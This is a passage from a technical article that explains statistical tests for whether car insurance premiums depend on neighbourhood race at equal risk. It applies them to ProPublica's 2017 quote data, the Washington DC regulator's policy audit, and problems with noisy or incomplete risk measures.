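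They also saw the effect on photographs. They tested whether a full face image helps to predict age once a model has seen the same image with one region masked. With a network already trained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%. When He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, its predictions got worse and the p-values fell for every region of the face.

A model can be wrong in the same places on new data, so running the test on data the models have not seen does not remove the bias. Pogodin and colleagues reduce it by training two models of the same variable on separate halves of the data, which makes their errors less alike. Each model has less data to learn from, but in their analysis the benefit outweighs this loss. They also use extra observations that lack one of the two tested variables, such as ZIP codes without quotes.

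### The right kind of model can still fail

Choosing the correct type of model is not enough if the fitting method selects the wrong model of that type. Maia Polo and colleagues showed this with 250 training observations and 500 covariates, which correspond to the risk variables in a pricing audit. The two tested variables were conditionally independent given the covariates. One depended linearly on the first five covariates and the other on the last five, so a linear model was correct for both.

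With more covariates than observations, infinitely many linear models fit the training data perfectly. The researchers compared two ways of choosing one. The LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets most of them to zero and suits a problem where only five covariates matter. The minimum-norm method takes the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which spreads the weight over all 500. They applied both methods to 100 training sets and ran the covariance measure at the 10% level each time. The LASSO kept the false-alarm rate much closer to 10%, while the minimum-norm fit made the test invalid for most training sets.

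An auditor who reports only that "a linear model" controlled for risk omits information that can decide the result. Reporting how well each model predicts new data is more informative, but even a model with a good average score can make errors that correlate with group shares.

### The Rao-Blackwellized predictor test

Maia Polo and colleagues designed a test that can tolerate a bad model of price. It changes the predictor comparison from the previous section. Instead of training a separate model without the group indicator, the auditor takes the model that uses it and averages the indicator out:

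1. On training data, fit a model g(R, A) that predicts price from risk and group.
2. For each risk level, average its predictions over the groups, using each group's share at that level: h(R) = Pr(A = 0 | R) g(R, 0) + Pr(A = 1 | R) g(R, 1).
3. On test data, subtract the squared error of g from the squared error of h for each driver.
4. Reject conditional independence if g is significantly more accurate than h.

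The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem, a classical result that averaging away irrelevant information improves an estimate. If price and group are independent at equal risk, any variation in g's predictions due to the group indicator is noise. Averaging it out reduces the expected squared error by exactly the variance of g's predictions across groups at each risk level, even if g predicts price poorly.

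In the example with three premium levels, a straight-line model with a group indicator wrongly gives group 1 a $21 discount. Its mean squared error is 112.5, against 222.8 for a straight line without the indicator, so the ordinary comparison produces a false alarm. Averaging out the discount with the true group shares lowers the error to 56.8. This is below the 112.5 of the model with the indicator, so the test correctly passes the insurer.

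The group shares can contain errors, as long as those errors reduce accuracy by less than averaging improves it. An auditor who assumed a 50% share at every risk level would get the plain straight line again, with its error of 222.8 and the same false alarm. A better price model leaves less room for error in the shares, because averaging improves it less. If g is exactly right and doesn't use the group indicator, averaging doesn't improve accuracy at all.

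The same advantage for h makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the insurer in the example adds a $10 surcharge for group 1 at every risk level. The straight-line model now estimates a discount of $11 instead of $21, so its group term still makes the predictions worse, and the insurer passes the test. Unless the auditor improved the price model, the test would miss any surcharge up to $21, no matter how many drivers the auditor added.

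In simulations with 800 training and 200 test observations, Maia Polo and colleagues fitted linear models to a relationship that was partly quadratic. The covariance measure and the ordinary predictor comparison failed to control false alarms as the quadratic part grew, while the new test controlled them when it had the true distribution of A given R. When that distribution was wrong, the new test controlled false alarms better than conditional randomisation but worse than the conditional permutation test. The new test also had somewhat lower power.

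The researchers also offer a variant for cases where the distribution of A given R is hard to estimate. It uses a second regression to predict g's output from risk alone. Pogodin and colleagues found this variant heavily biased against rejecting conditional independence and derived a correction. On California car insurance prices, both original versions did not reject conditional independence, while every other test in their comparison did.

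### Monitoring prices as they arrive

The tests so far assume that the auditor collects the data once and tests once. An insurer that checks its own quotes every month has many chances to raise a false alarm. With twelve separate monthly tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets against independence. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Before each new batch of data arrives, the auditor decides what fraction λ of the money to bet and fixes a rule for the payoff V. The money W then changes to

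W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t V_t)

If the expected payoff is never positive under independence, no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the results after every batch and reject independence as soon as the money reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period.

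The payoff comes from the kernel test, which measures whether price and group residuals in the new batch are related in the same way as in past data, then divides the result by the strength of that relationship in the past data. The payoff is close to 1 if there is real dependence, even weak dependence. Betting 20% of the money each time at a payoff of 1 would reach $20 after 17 batches, or 340 observations at He and Sutherland's batch size of 20.

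A payoff below −1 could leave the auditor in debt, so the method cuts payoffs off at −1. Removing the worst losses raises the average payoff, and the method compensates by subtracting a small amount beforehand. It estimates this amount by assuming that the payoff roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero.

Repeated monitoring makes the prediction errors from the earlier examples more dangerous. A small bias that would go unnoticed in one test can turn a fair bet into a slightly favourable one, and the gains compound. He and Sutherland bound the damage over T batches:

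Pr(false alarm by batch T) ≤ α × exp(λ₁U₁ + … + λ_T U_T)

where U_t is an upper limit on the average unearned payoff in batch t. If λ is 0.2 and U is 0.01 throughout, the 5% guarantee weakens to 6.1% after 100 batches and 37% after 1,000.

U_t has three parts. The first is the product of the errors in the price and group models, and it should shrink as the auditor retrains the models on more data. The other two come from the normal approximation and from estimating the spread of the payoffs. They depend on the batch size and do not shrink just because monitoring continues. If the batch size is fixed and the bets stay large, the bound eventually exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

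The bound also contains constants and model errors that an auditor would not know, so it shows what makes the test safer but cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate for a report. It assumes that observations keep arriving independently from one distribution, which would no longer be true if the insurer's customers or tariff changed. It covers only false alarms, not how soon the test will detect a real difference. In He and Sutherland's experiments, the method generally had a much lower false-alarm rate than earlier sequential tests when all of them had to learn the models as data arrived.

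### Neighbouring areas share prices

Insurers usually set prices by rating territory, a group of neighbouring areas that share a location factor. A fictional driver gets the same quote in every ZIP code of a territory, so 20 ZIP codes may provide little more information than one. Neighbouring ZIP codes also tend to have similar populations. Standard versions of all these tests nonetheless treat each ZIP code as an independent observation.

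Suppose an auditor has 1,000 ZIP codes in 50 territories of 20, and the products of residuals have a correlation of 0.5 within a territory. The variance of their average is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what the usual formula gives, so the sample is only as informative as about 95 independent ZIP codes. A test at a nominal 5% level would give a false positive about 55% of the time, even with perfect models of price and group.

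The usual remedy is to add up the products within each territory and calculate the standard error from the 50 totals. This works poorly with only a few territories. It also understates the uncertainty if neighbouring territories resemble each other, in which case the auditor needs to group them into larger blocks. Training and test data should come from different territories. Otherwise a flexible model can memorise a territory's price from one of its ZIP codes and appear to predict the others well.

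Researchers sometimes check a test by shuffling real premiums among ZIP codes of similar risk and counting how often the test still rejects. Maia Polo and colleagues did this with 20 risk groups. Shuffling breaks up the territories as well as any link between price and group membership, so a test can pass this check and still give false alarms on the unshuffled premiums.

### Some risk levels contain only one group

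In a segregated state, nearly all the areas with the highest claims costs may be minority areas. At a risk level with only one group, conditional independence holds automatically because there is no other group to compare. The covariance measure gives such levels no weight if its models are right, so an insurer could charge drivers at those levels any amount and still pass.

Where only one group has drivers at a given risk level, a straight-line regression compares the groups by extrapolating. Suppose group 0 has 50 drivers with expected claims of $200 and 50 at $300, while group 1 has 20 at $300 and 80 at $400. Premiums at the three risk levels are $300, $330 and $420, regardless of group. The regression estimates that group 1 pays about $18 more at equal risk, but only 70 of the 200 drivers are at a risk level found in both groups, and all 70 pay $330.

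An auditor should report how many drivers or areas have a counterpart of similar risk in the other group, and limit the conclusion to those.

### Testing many insurers

If a regulator tests 30 insurers at the 5% level and all of them meet the criterion, it can expect 1.5 false alarms on average. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 79%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 30, so that T has to exceed about 3.14 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but makes smaller disparities harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the insurers flagged, which may suit a regulator who is choosing whom to investigate further.

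Neither correction helps if the test is biased. All 30 audits would probably use the same risk figures, group shares and map, so one bad model of group membership could produce false alarms for many insurers at once. Twenty rejections would then be much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones. Taking a majority vote across the insurers in each state, as He and Sutherland did, has the same weakness and can also hide a single insurer that charges by group.

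Unreported tests also count toward the number of tests. An auditor who tries several kernels, risk bands and models and keeps the smallest p-value has run several tests on each insurer. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the method before seeing the prices, or by choosing it on one set of territories and testing on another.

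## What have these tests found in car insurance quotes?

Researchers have tried most of these tests on the same set of car insurance quotes. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, assembled the quotes with the magazine Consumer Reports for an investigation published in April 2017. The reporters wanted to know whether drivers in minority neighbourhoods pay more than drivers in other neighbourhoods where insurers pay out similar amounts in claims.

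### One driver, thousands of addresses

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains the design, which uses a single imaginary driver, the 30-year-old teacher with the Toyota Camry. She has a clean record, drives about 13,000 miles a year and wants liability cover of up to $100,000 for property damage and $100,000 per injured person. Only her ZIP code changes, so any difference between one insurer's quotes is due to her address. The price, P, is her premium for liability cover, which pays for harm to other people and their property.

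To measure risk, the reporters asked the insurance commissioners of all 50 states and Washington, DC, for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. The risk measure, R, is the amount that insurers paid out on liability claims in a ZIP code, divided by the number of cars they insured there. The data cover nearly the whole market in California and Missouri and about 70% of it in Texas. The audit therefore compares each company's prices with the claims of the market as a whole.

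The group indicator, A, shows whether a ZIP code is classified as minority. The cut-off was a minority share of 50% in Illinois and Missouri and 66% in Texas. For California, the reporters used the state's list of 145 "underserved" ZIP codes, which also have below-median incomes and many uninsured drivers.

For each company, the reporters fitted two smoothing splines (flexible curves) that predict the premium from average claims, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest. They then divided the average predicted premium in minority ZIP codes by the average in the others, so a ratio of 1.10 means that predicted premiums are 10% higher in minority ZIP codes. They calculated this ratio only for ZIP codes with average claims above $250 per car ($200 in Illinois), where the two groups had similar risk on average.

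| State | ZIP codes with quotes | Years of claims data | Companies with a gap above 10% | Median ratio | Range of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,816 | 2007–2011 | 8 of 21 | 1.07 | 0.98 to 1.33 |
| Illinois | 1,413 | 2012–2014 | 33 of 34 | 1.21 | 1.09 to 2.10 |
| Missouri | 1,009 | 2011–2015 | 21 of 25 | 1.25 | 0.99 to 1.41 |
| Texas | 2,023 | 2011–2015 | 9 of 18 | 1.09 | 1.01 to 1.15 |

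Counting companies makes the evidence look broader than it is, because companies in the same insurance group often have nearly identical prices. The eight California companies belong to three groups: USAA, Nationwide and Liberty Mutual.

Illinois had gaps at every level of risk. In the other three states, the gaps appeared only in the riskiest areas, where premiums rose with risk in minority ZIP codes but stayed about the same in other ZIP codes.

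The Illinois curves fit the data poorly. Average claims explained at most 14% of the variation in any company's premiums across minority ZIP codes, and at most 36% across the others. The highest ratio in the study, 2.10 for a subsidiary of Pekin, came from two curves that explained 1% and 3% of the variation. ProPublica acknowledged that such averages might be imprecise, but got similar results from medians and from the actual premiums. It also suggested that the poor fit meant premiums had little to do with risk. The fit could also be poor because three years of claims are too few to measure the risk of a small ZIP code.

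The main article, ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, illustrates the gap with two parts of Chicago. Insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in mostly minority East Garfield Park and $216 in largely white Lake View. Yet Geico Casualty quoted a safe 30-year-old female driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View. Illinois has required insurers to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago since 1972, so the $71 difference must come from property damage cover.

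That law also limits how far prices can differ within the city. ProPublica analysed Chicago separately and found gaps above 10% at eight companies and almost none at others. State Farm's main company had a ratio of 1.19 in the Illinois analysis and 0.995 in Chicago.

### The insurers' objections

The industry's fullest reply came from James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), he objected that the reporters had compared one person's price with the claims of everyone in her ZIP code.

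Lynch gave an example with two ZIP codes. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year costs an insurer $200 in claims, and one who covers 5,000 miles costs $100, wherever they live. Everyone in the first ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in the second, a minority area, drives 5,000. An insurer quotes a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both. Her premium equals average claims in the first ZIP code but is twice average claims in the second. According to Lynch, ProPublica would call these equal quotes discriminatory. The institute had hired an actuarial firm, Pinnacle, to review the study, and Lynch reported that the firm agreed with him.

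In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had compared premiums in minority ZIP codes with premiums in whiter ZIP codes that had similar accident costs. Lynch's two ZIP codes have different average claims, so the study would not have compared them.

A small change to the example brings the problem back. Suppose insurers pay out $150 per car in both ZIP codes, but everyone in the minority area drives 5,000 miles a year at $30 in claims per 1,000 miles, while everyone in the other area drives 10,000 miles at $15 per 1,000. A 10,000-mile driver would then cost $300 in the minority area and $150 in the other. An insurer that charged her expected cost would charge her twice as much in the minority area, and the audit would find a large price gap at equal R.

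This would explain ProPublica's results only if people in minority ZIP codes drove less than people in other ZIP codes with the same average claims, or were cheaper to insure in some other way. Lynch gave no figures showing either. ProPublica replied that it had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles and found consistent results. But if an insurer multiplies a base rate by a location factor, the price ratio between two ZIP codes is the same for every driver, so each new profile largely repeats the same comparison.

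Lynch also pointed out that drivers buy different amounts of cover. If people in minority ZIP codes choose lower limits, the same accidents lead to smaller payouts, and R understates the risk there. This could affect the results in Illinois, Missouri and Texas. California's claims data include only what a minimum policy would have paid, so differences in cover cannot explain the gaps there.

The California Department of Insurance called the methodology flawed, and the Illinois regulator called it incomplete and oversimplified. California also objected that one insurer's losses in a ZIP code can differ significantly from the industry average. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses by ZIP code in a 2015 California filing. Those losses had a correlation of only 0.43 with the state's figures, which supports the department's premise. But when ProPublica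 used them as the risk measure, the gap at Nationwide's Allied subsidiary grew from 14% to 21%. For the other companies, ProPublica could only argue that differences between insurers were unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. It invited the industry to release the loss figures.

### What California's regulator found in the rate filings

Five months later, in September 2017, ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates* reported that the California department had used the study's methodology to develop a new way of reviewing rate filings, and had then required Nationwide and USAA to adjust their rates. The department had not changed its public position.

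The gap came partly from a California rule for ZIP codes with few drivers. If an insurer has too little data to estimate a ZIP code's risk, it can group that ZIP code with its neighbours. ZIP codes with too little data tend to be rural and relatively white. When an insurer groups a risky one with safer neighbours, drivers in the risky ZIP code pay less than the state's claims figures would justify. Minority areas with the same R then look overcharged, even though the insurer departed from the state's figures by undercharging drivers elsewhere. This would also help to explain why premiums in California's whiter areas rose so little with risk.

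A deputy commissioner said that Nationwide had made a "procedural error" in applying the rule, and that USAA had not used the latest industry-wide figures where its own data were insufficient. The department expected the changes to remove most of the gap at both companies. It was still investigating Liberty Mutual, which had the largest gap in the state.

The companies rejected ProPublica's account. Nationwide denied any connection between its new rates and the study. USAA said it had finished months of calculations before the state published the newer figures, and that the department had approved its original filing. The department said the study had not revealed "valid legal issues" and declined to examine past premiums. Consumers Union (2017), the policy arm of Consumer Reports, wrote to the department that it should have examined them.

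### Kernel tests, insurer by insurer

ProPublica's ratios show how large the gaps between groups are, but the p-values in its tables concern only the link between premiums and risk. Later in 2017, Ritov and colleagues tested the gaps by running a kernel test on the 98,441 quotes for the teacher, separately for each insurance group. In California they tested P against two versions of A: the minority share of each ZIP code's population and the state's underserved label. The table shows their p-values alongside ProPublica's ratios.

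| Insurance group in California | p-value, minority share | p-value, underserved label | ProPublica's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Berkshire Hathaway (Geico) | 0.488 | 0.456 | 1.03 |
| Farmers | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.07 |
| Liberty Mutual | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.12 to 1.33 |
| Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 | 1.02 |
| Nationwide | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.10 to 1.14 |
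| Progressive | < 0.001 | 0.365 | 1.05 to 1.07 |
| State Farm | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.06 |
| USAA | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.18 to 1.19 |

Six of the nine insurer groups failed both tests. Mercury and Berkshire Hathaway, whose ratios are close to 1, passed both. In Illinois, where Ritov and colleagues left out Chicago, all 15 groups failed with p-values below 0.001, and so did all eight in Texas.

Allstate failed the test as decisively as Liberty Mutual, even though it charged about 2% less in risky minority ZIP codes than in similar ones elsewhere. Both results can hold because a kernel test responds to any dependence, in either direction and at any level of risk, while ProPublica's ratio compares averages in the riskiest areas only. The p-values alone don't show that Liberty Mutual charged more in risky minority ZIP codes while Allstate charged less.

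A very small p-value can also accompany a very small price gap. Ritov and colleagues regressed the property damage premiums of Garrison, a USAA subsidiary, on risk and white share, and every coefficient was significant at the 0.001 level. They then estimated the difference for individual customers, on the admittedly unrealistic assumption that Garrison insures the same number of cars in every ZIP code. By this estimate, white customers paid an average of $1.54 less than their area's risk predicted and minority customers paid $1.65 more, a gap of $3.19. Within each group, premiums varied around the prediction with a standard deviation of more than $25.

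The price gap between white and minority customers is smaller than the gap between mostly white and mostly minority ZIP codes, because most ZIP codes are mixed. Suppose customers in a 90% white area pay $20 less than customers in a 10% white area of the same size and risk. A tenth of each group lives in the area where the other group is the majority, so across the two areas white customers pay on average only $16 less than minority customers.

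### The cut-off for a minority ZIP code

Progressive failed the test on minority share but passed the one on the underserved label. To investigate, Ritov and colleagues replaced the label with a cut-off, counting a ZIP code as minority if its minority share was at least 10%, then 20%, and so on.

| Cut-off | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
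| p-value | 0.297 | 0.778 | 0.698 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.009 |

At the 5% significance level, Progressive fails the test at four of the nine cut-offs. An auditor who followed ProPublica's 50% rule for Illinois would flag the company, but one who used a 70% cut-off would not.

A cut-off can hide a price difference completely. Suppose four ZIP codes with equal risk have minority shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and an insurer charges $400, $440, $440 and $400. A 50% cut-off puts one $400 area and one $440 area on each side, so the two groups have identical prices and no test can find a difference between them. A 30% cut-off compares one $400 area with three that average about $427. A very high or low cut-off may also leave few ZIP codes on one side, which reduces the test's power.

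If a price is independent of minority share at equal risk, it must also be independent of any yes-or-no label based solely on that share. One genuine failure is therefore enough to show that the price depends on minority share, even if it passes at other cut-offs. Running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, but the results at 40% and 50% remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0056. Together with the direct test on minority share, these results make it hard to attribute Progressive's failure to the choice of cut-off.

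The underserved label depends on income and uninsured drivers as well as minority share. Only a third of the California ZIP codes with a minority share above 60% count as underserved. Progressive passed the test with that label, so the test found no dependence on the combination of race, poverty and lack of insurance, but this doesn't rule out dependence on race alone. Testing the minority share directly avoids having to choose a cut-off.

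### Testing the tests on shuffled prices

Nobody knows whether conditional independence holds for real premiums, so a rejection could be correct or a false alarm. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore ran the tests on premiums shuffled within 20 levels of risk. On these shuffled premiums, a sound test at the 10% level should flag no more than about one company in ten in each state.

The two versions of the Rao-Blackwellized predictor test controlled false alarms better than the generalised covariance measure, the ordinary predictor comparison, conditional randomisation and the conditional permutation test. Errors in the logistic model of group membership may partly explain the difference, because the Rao-Blackwellized test is designed to tolerate some such error.

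Maia Polo and colleagues then returned to the real premiums and pooled all the companies in each state. Every method found the strongest evidence in Illinois, followed by Texas, Missouri and California. They took this as support for ProPublica's findings. But ProPublica's ratios would put Missouri ahead of Texas, since the median gap was 25% in Missouri and 9% in Texas. One likely reason for the difference is that Texas has twice as many ZIP codes, and a smaller gap in a larger sample can produce stronger evidence. ProPublica's ratios also leave out the less risky areas, which the pooled tests include.

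The result depends most on the choice of test in California. Pogodin and colleagues found that all the tests except the two original Rao-Blackwellized ones rejected independence there. Those two cautious tests may have missed a real difference, or the others may have produced false positives. The separate results for each insurer suggest another problem with pooling, because a single result for California has to cover both Mercury and Liberty Mutual.

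He and Sutherland compared sequential tests on the same data. In two cases, the rival methods had false-alarm rates close to 100%. A rejection by such a test is almost no evidence that the insurer's prices depend on group, because the test nearly always rejects even when they don't.

The Illinois finding is therefore fairly robust to the choice of method. Splines, kernel tests and predictor comparisons make different assumptions about how price varies with risk, so a gap that appears in all of them probably isn't caused by one badly fitted curve. But all these analyses used the same quotes, claims averages and map. If people in minority ZIP codes drive less than people in other areas with the same average claims, every test would reject conditional independence for that reason, and so would any further test on the same data. The p-values are also probably all too small, because none of the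 analyses allowed for prices shared within a territory. Changing the risk measure, which so far only Nationwide's filing has made possible, is much more informative than changing the test.

### An audit of real policies in Washington, DC

ProPublica's data contain no customers, but the District of Columbia's insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), collected 23 insurers' records of actual policies from 2019 to 2021 (DISB, 2024). It released a draft of the results in May 2024. The full account is in DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*.

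ProPublica kept the driver fixed and varied the address. The District doesn't let insurers set prices by territory, so any gap in the audit there has to come from other characteristics of drivers, their cars or their policies.

DISB limited the main analysis to policies with one car and one driver, which make up 64% of the total. Insurers had no record of race, so a consultancy, ORCAA, inferred each policyholder's most likely race from name and address. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, $326 more than white drivers, who paid $705. Hispanic drivers paid $849, and Asian and Pacific Islander drivers paid $722.

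ORCAA then ran a series of linear regressions of premium on race, adding control variables one after another. Controlling for the driver's age and driving record, the type of payment and the age of the car reduced the gap between Black and white drivers to $295. The full list of controls, which included marital status, coverage limits and any earlier lapse in cover, reduced it to $271. The controls explained about a sixth of the original gap. Using the logarithm of the premium gave much the same result.

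DISB calculated the $271 gap after controlling only for what it calls "allowed factors". A factor qualified if it had either a plausible explanation for its link with losses or no expected strong correlation with race. DISB did not collect data on credit scores, homeownership discounts or the value of the car, so the gap includes the effects of all three. DISB says that it did not attempt an actuarial analysis, and the figure is not a gap at equal risk in an actuary's sense.

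Claims point in the other direction. For 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, DISB could compare premiums with the losses that followed.

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |

Insurers paid out 60 cents in claims for every dollar of premium from Black drivers, compared with 36 cents for white drivers. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference, because an insurer has some costs for every policy whether or not the driver claims, and those costs take up a larger share of a small premium. Comparing dollar amounts avoids this problem. Black drivers paid $314 more in premiums than white drivers and cost insurers $355 more in claims, so the extra premiums fell $41 short of the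 extra claims.

However, averages for whole groups can't show whether two drivers of equal risk pay the same. Careful Black drivers could be overpaying while riskier ones underpay. Checking that would require a risk estimate for each driver. A driver's own claims are a poor substitute, since 85% of drivers had none.

Carrier Management (2024) reported that insurers were quick to say the study confirmed that their prices were not unfairly discriminatory. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, called the methodology flawed but argued that the study still did not support the idea of unfair discrimination. DISB concluded that there may be an unintentional bias. The insurers and DISB disagree mainly about how to measure risk. Black drivers are not overcharged on average if R is what each group costs in claims, but they pay $271 more if R includes only the factors that DISB allows.

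DISB also followed premiums over 84,565 renewals. Each claim in one period raised the next premium by about $30, and by nearly the same amount for Black and white drivers. But among drivers with the same previous premium and number of claims, Black drivers' new premiums were $35 higher, which DISB called a "Black penalty". Most of that $35 could reflect the existing gap between Black and white drivers' premiums. In the regression without race, a $1 difference in the old premium predicted a difference of about 91.5 cents in the new one. A gap that stayed at $326 could therefore account for up to $28 of the race coefficient, even if insurers treated all renewals alike.

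The regulator collected quotes as well as premiums, and the quotes showed a similar pattern by race. Quotes from agents were lower than quotes through other channels, such as websites, and had a smaller racial gap, but Black consumers were less likely to get quotes from an agent. ProPublica's design could not have detected this, because it used one standard quote from each company in each ZIP code.

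## What if the risk measure is noisy, incomplete or biased?

In the District of Columbia audit, the conclusion about whether Black drivers were overcharged depended on the risk measure, R. A test of P ⟂ A | R takes R as given, so even a statistically sound test can mislead if R measures risk badly. The direction of the error depends on what is wrong with R.

### Noise makes the costlier group look overcharged

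An insurer with perfectly accurate prices can fail an audit because the auditor's risk figures contain random error. Let C be a driver's true expected claims cost, and suppose the insurer charges a price P = C. The auditor sees only R, which is C plus an error with mean zero. Within each group, C and the error are normally distributed with variances τ² and σ², respectively. C has mean μ₀ in group 0 and μ₁ in group 1.

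The reliability of R is the share of its variation within a group that reflects true differences in cost:

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A driver whose recorded cost is above the group's average has probably had some bad luck, so the best estimate of the true cost lies between the two:

E[C | R = r, A = g] = μ_g + k(r − μ_g) = kr + (1 − k)μ_g

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same step to analyse noisy evaluation scores. Since the price equals C, subtracting group 0's average from group 1's gives the price gap at equal recorded risk:

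gap = (1 − k)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose group 0 costs $400 on average and group 1 costs $450. Among drivers with a recorded cost of $450 and a reliability of 0.8, the true cost averages $440 in group 0 and $450 in group 1. The audit therefore finds that group 1 pays $10 more at equal risk. At a reliability of 0.5, the averages are $425 and $450, so the gap is $25. A linear regression of price on recorded cost and group gives the same gaps even if costs are not normally distributed, as long as the errors average zero in both groups and are unrelated to true cost.

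Noise in the risk measure makes the group with the higher true cost look overcharged. If group 1's true cost were $50 lower than the other group's, a reliability of 0.8 would make group 1 look undercharged by $10, which would hide a real $10 surcharge.

The formula requires the reliability within groups. Reliability across all drivers is higher because it includes the difference between groups as true variation. If costs have a standard deviation of $50 within each of two equal groups, a reliability of 0.5 within groups corresponds to 0.56 overall, and an auditor who used 0.56 would expect a gap of $22 instead of $25.

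More data makes this false alarm more likely, as it does when the price model is poor. Suppose true costs have a standard deviation of $100 within each group, the groups are the same size, and the reliability is 0.8. A regression test at the 5% level would flag the accurate insurer 19% of the time with 100 drivers, 59% with 400 and 93% with 1,000. Unlike with a poor price model, better modelling of price or group membership would not help, because price does depend on group at equal *recorded* risk. It would be a mistake to read this result as a gap at equal *true* risk.

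Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days and controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4. The correlation between sales and deaths fell from 0.49 to 0.33 but remained highly significant. The correlation disappeared when they controlled for the recorded temperature instead. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and the correlation was still significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of the runs.

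They also calculated false-alarm rates for a 5% test under conditions common in research. With 300 observations and correlations of 0.4 between the control and the other two variables, the rate was 9% at a reliability of 0.8 and 19% at 0.4. With 30,000 observations and correlations of 0.2, the rates at those reliabilities were 25% and 76%.

In Westfall and Yarkoni's results, false alarms become rarer again when reliability is very low, because the noise they add to both predictors eventually hides every relationship. An auditor who knows each driver's group exactly would not see this decline. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) gives an example in which only the noise in the control grows, and the spurious partial correlation keeps rising towards the correlation found with no control.

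A noisy control is usually still better than none. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) shows that adjusting for a mismeasured variable reduces bias in many realistic situations. In simulations from *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a noisy control also removed part of the bias, but larger samples did not remove the rest.

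Noisier records for one group can also create a gap between groups with the same average cost. Suppose both groups average $400, but reliability is 0.5 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. At a recorded cost of $500, true cost averages $450 in group 0 and $480 in group 1, so accurate prices look like a $30 surcharge on group 1. At a recorded cost of $300, they look like a $30 discount. Claims figures for thinly populated, mostly white rural ZIP codes are probably noisier than those for cities, which may be one reason ProPublica found gaps only in the riskiest areas of three states.

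Random error has a limited effect on the averages of large groups, so comparing those averages gives a rough check on how much noise can explain. In the Illinois data that Huang and Hooker used, average claims were 11.6% higher in the 104 majority-minority ZIP codes than in the others, and average premiums were 35.5% higher. If premiums were proportional to true cost, they would also differ by about 12%, however noisy the figure for each ZIP code. Noise alone therefore cannot explain the Illinois gap, but a systematic error in R or a legitimate factor that R omits could.

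### Missing factors can create a gap or hide one

Suppose drivers who park on the street cost an insurer $60 a year more than drivers with a garage, and the insurer charges them that much more. If the risk measure R ignores parking, and 70% of group 1 but only 30% of group 0 park on the street at each level of R, group 1 will appear to pay $60 × 0.4 = $24 more at equal risk. If the percentages were reversed, the same omission would hide a real $24 surcharge on group 1.

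In general, the error equals the factor's effect on the price multiplied by the difference in the factor between groups *at equal R*. Even a factor that strongly affects prices causes no error if it is equally common in both groups, or if R already reflects the difference between them.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, consider omitted-variable bias the norm. In their example, a lender considers payment history, but the researcher has no record of it. If payment history correlates with race, the regression can suggest discrimination where there is none.

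Insurance audits omit many factors that affect premiums. Huang and Hooker's regressions controlled for the state's claims figures and for whether a ZIP code was in Chicago. These controls and the minority indicator together explained an average of 44% of the variation in an insurer's premiums. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that approved factors they could not observe, including territory and tier assignments, might explain part of the gap.

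The low percentage does not show how large the error is, because the unexplained variation may be unrelated to group membership. It also does not show that the missing factors are legitimate. An insurer's territory factor might reflect accident costs, or it might be a proxy for group membership, which the audit is meant to detect.

### Claims costs can reflect unequal treatment

Recorded claims costs depend on how insurers handle claims as well as on how people drive. Suppose two groups cause the same accidents, but insurers contest claims against group 0 drivers more vigorously, so they pay $400 a year for each group 0 driver and $440 for each group 1 driver. An insurer that bases its prices on these payouts will pass the audit, even though group 1 drivers pay $40 more for the same driving. If it instead charged both groups the same for the same driving, it would appear to give group 1 a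 discount.

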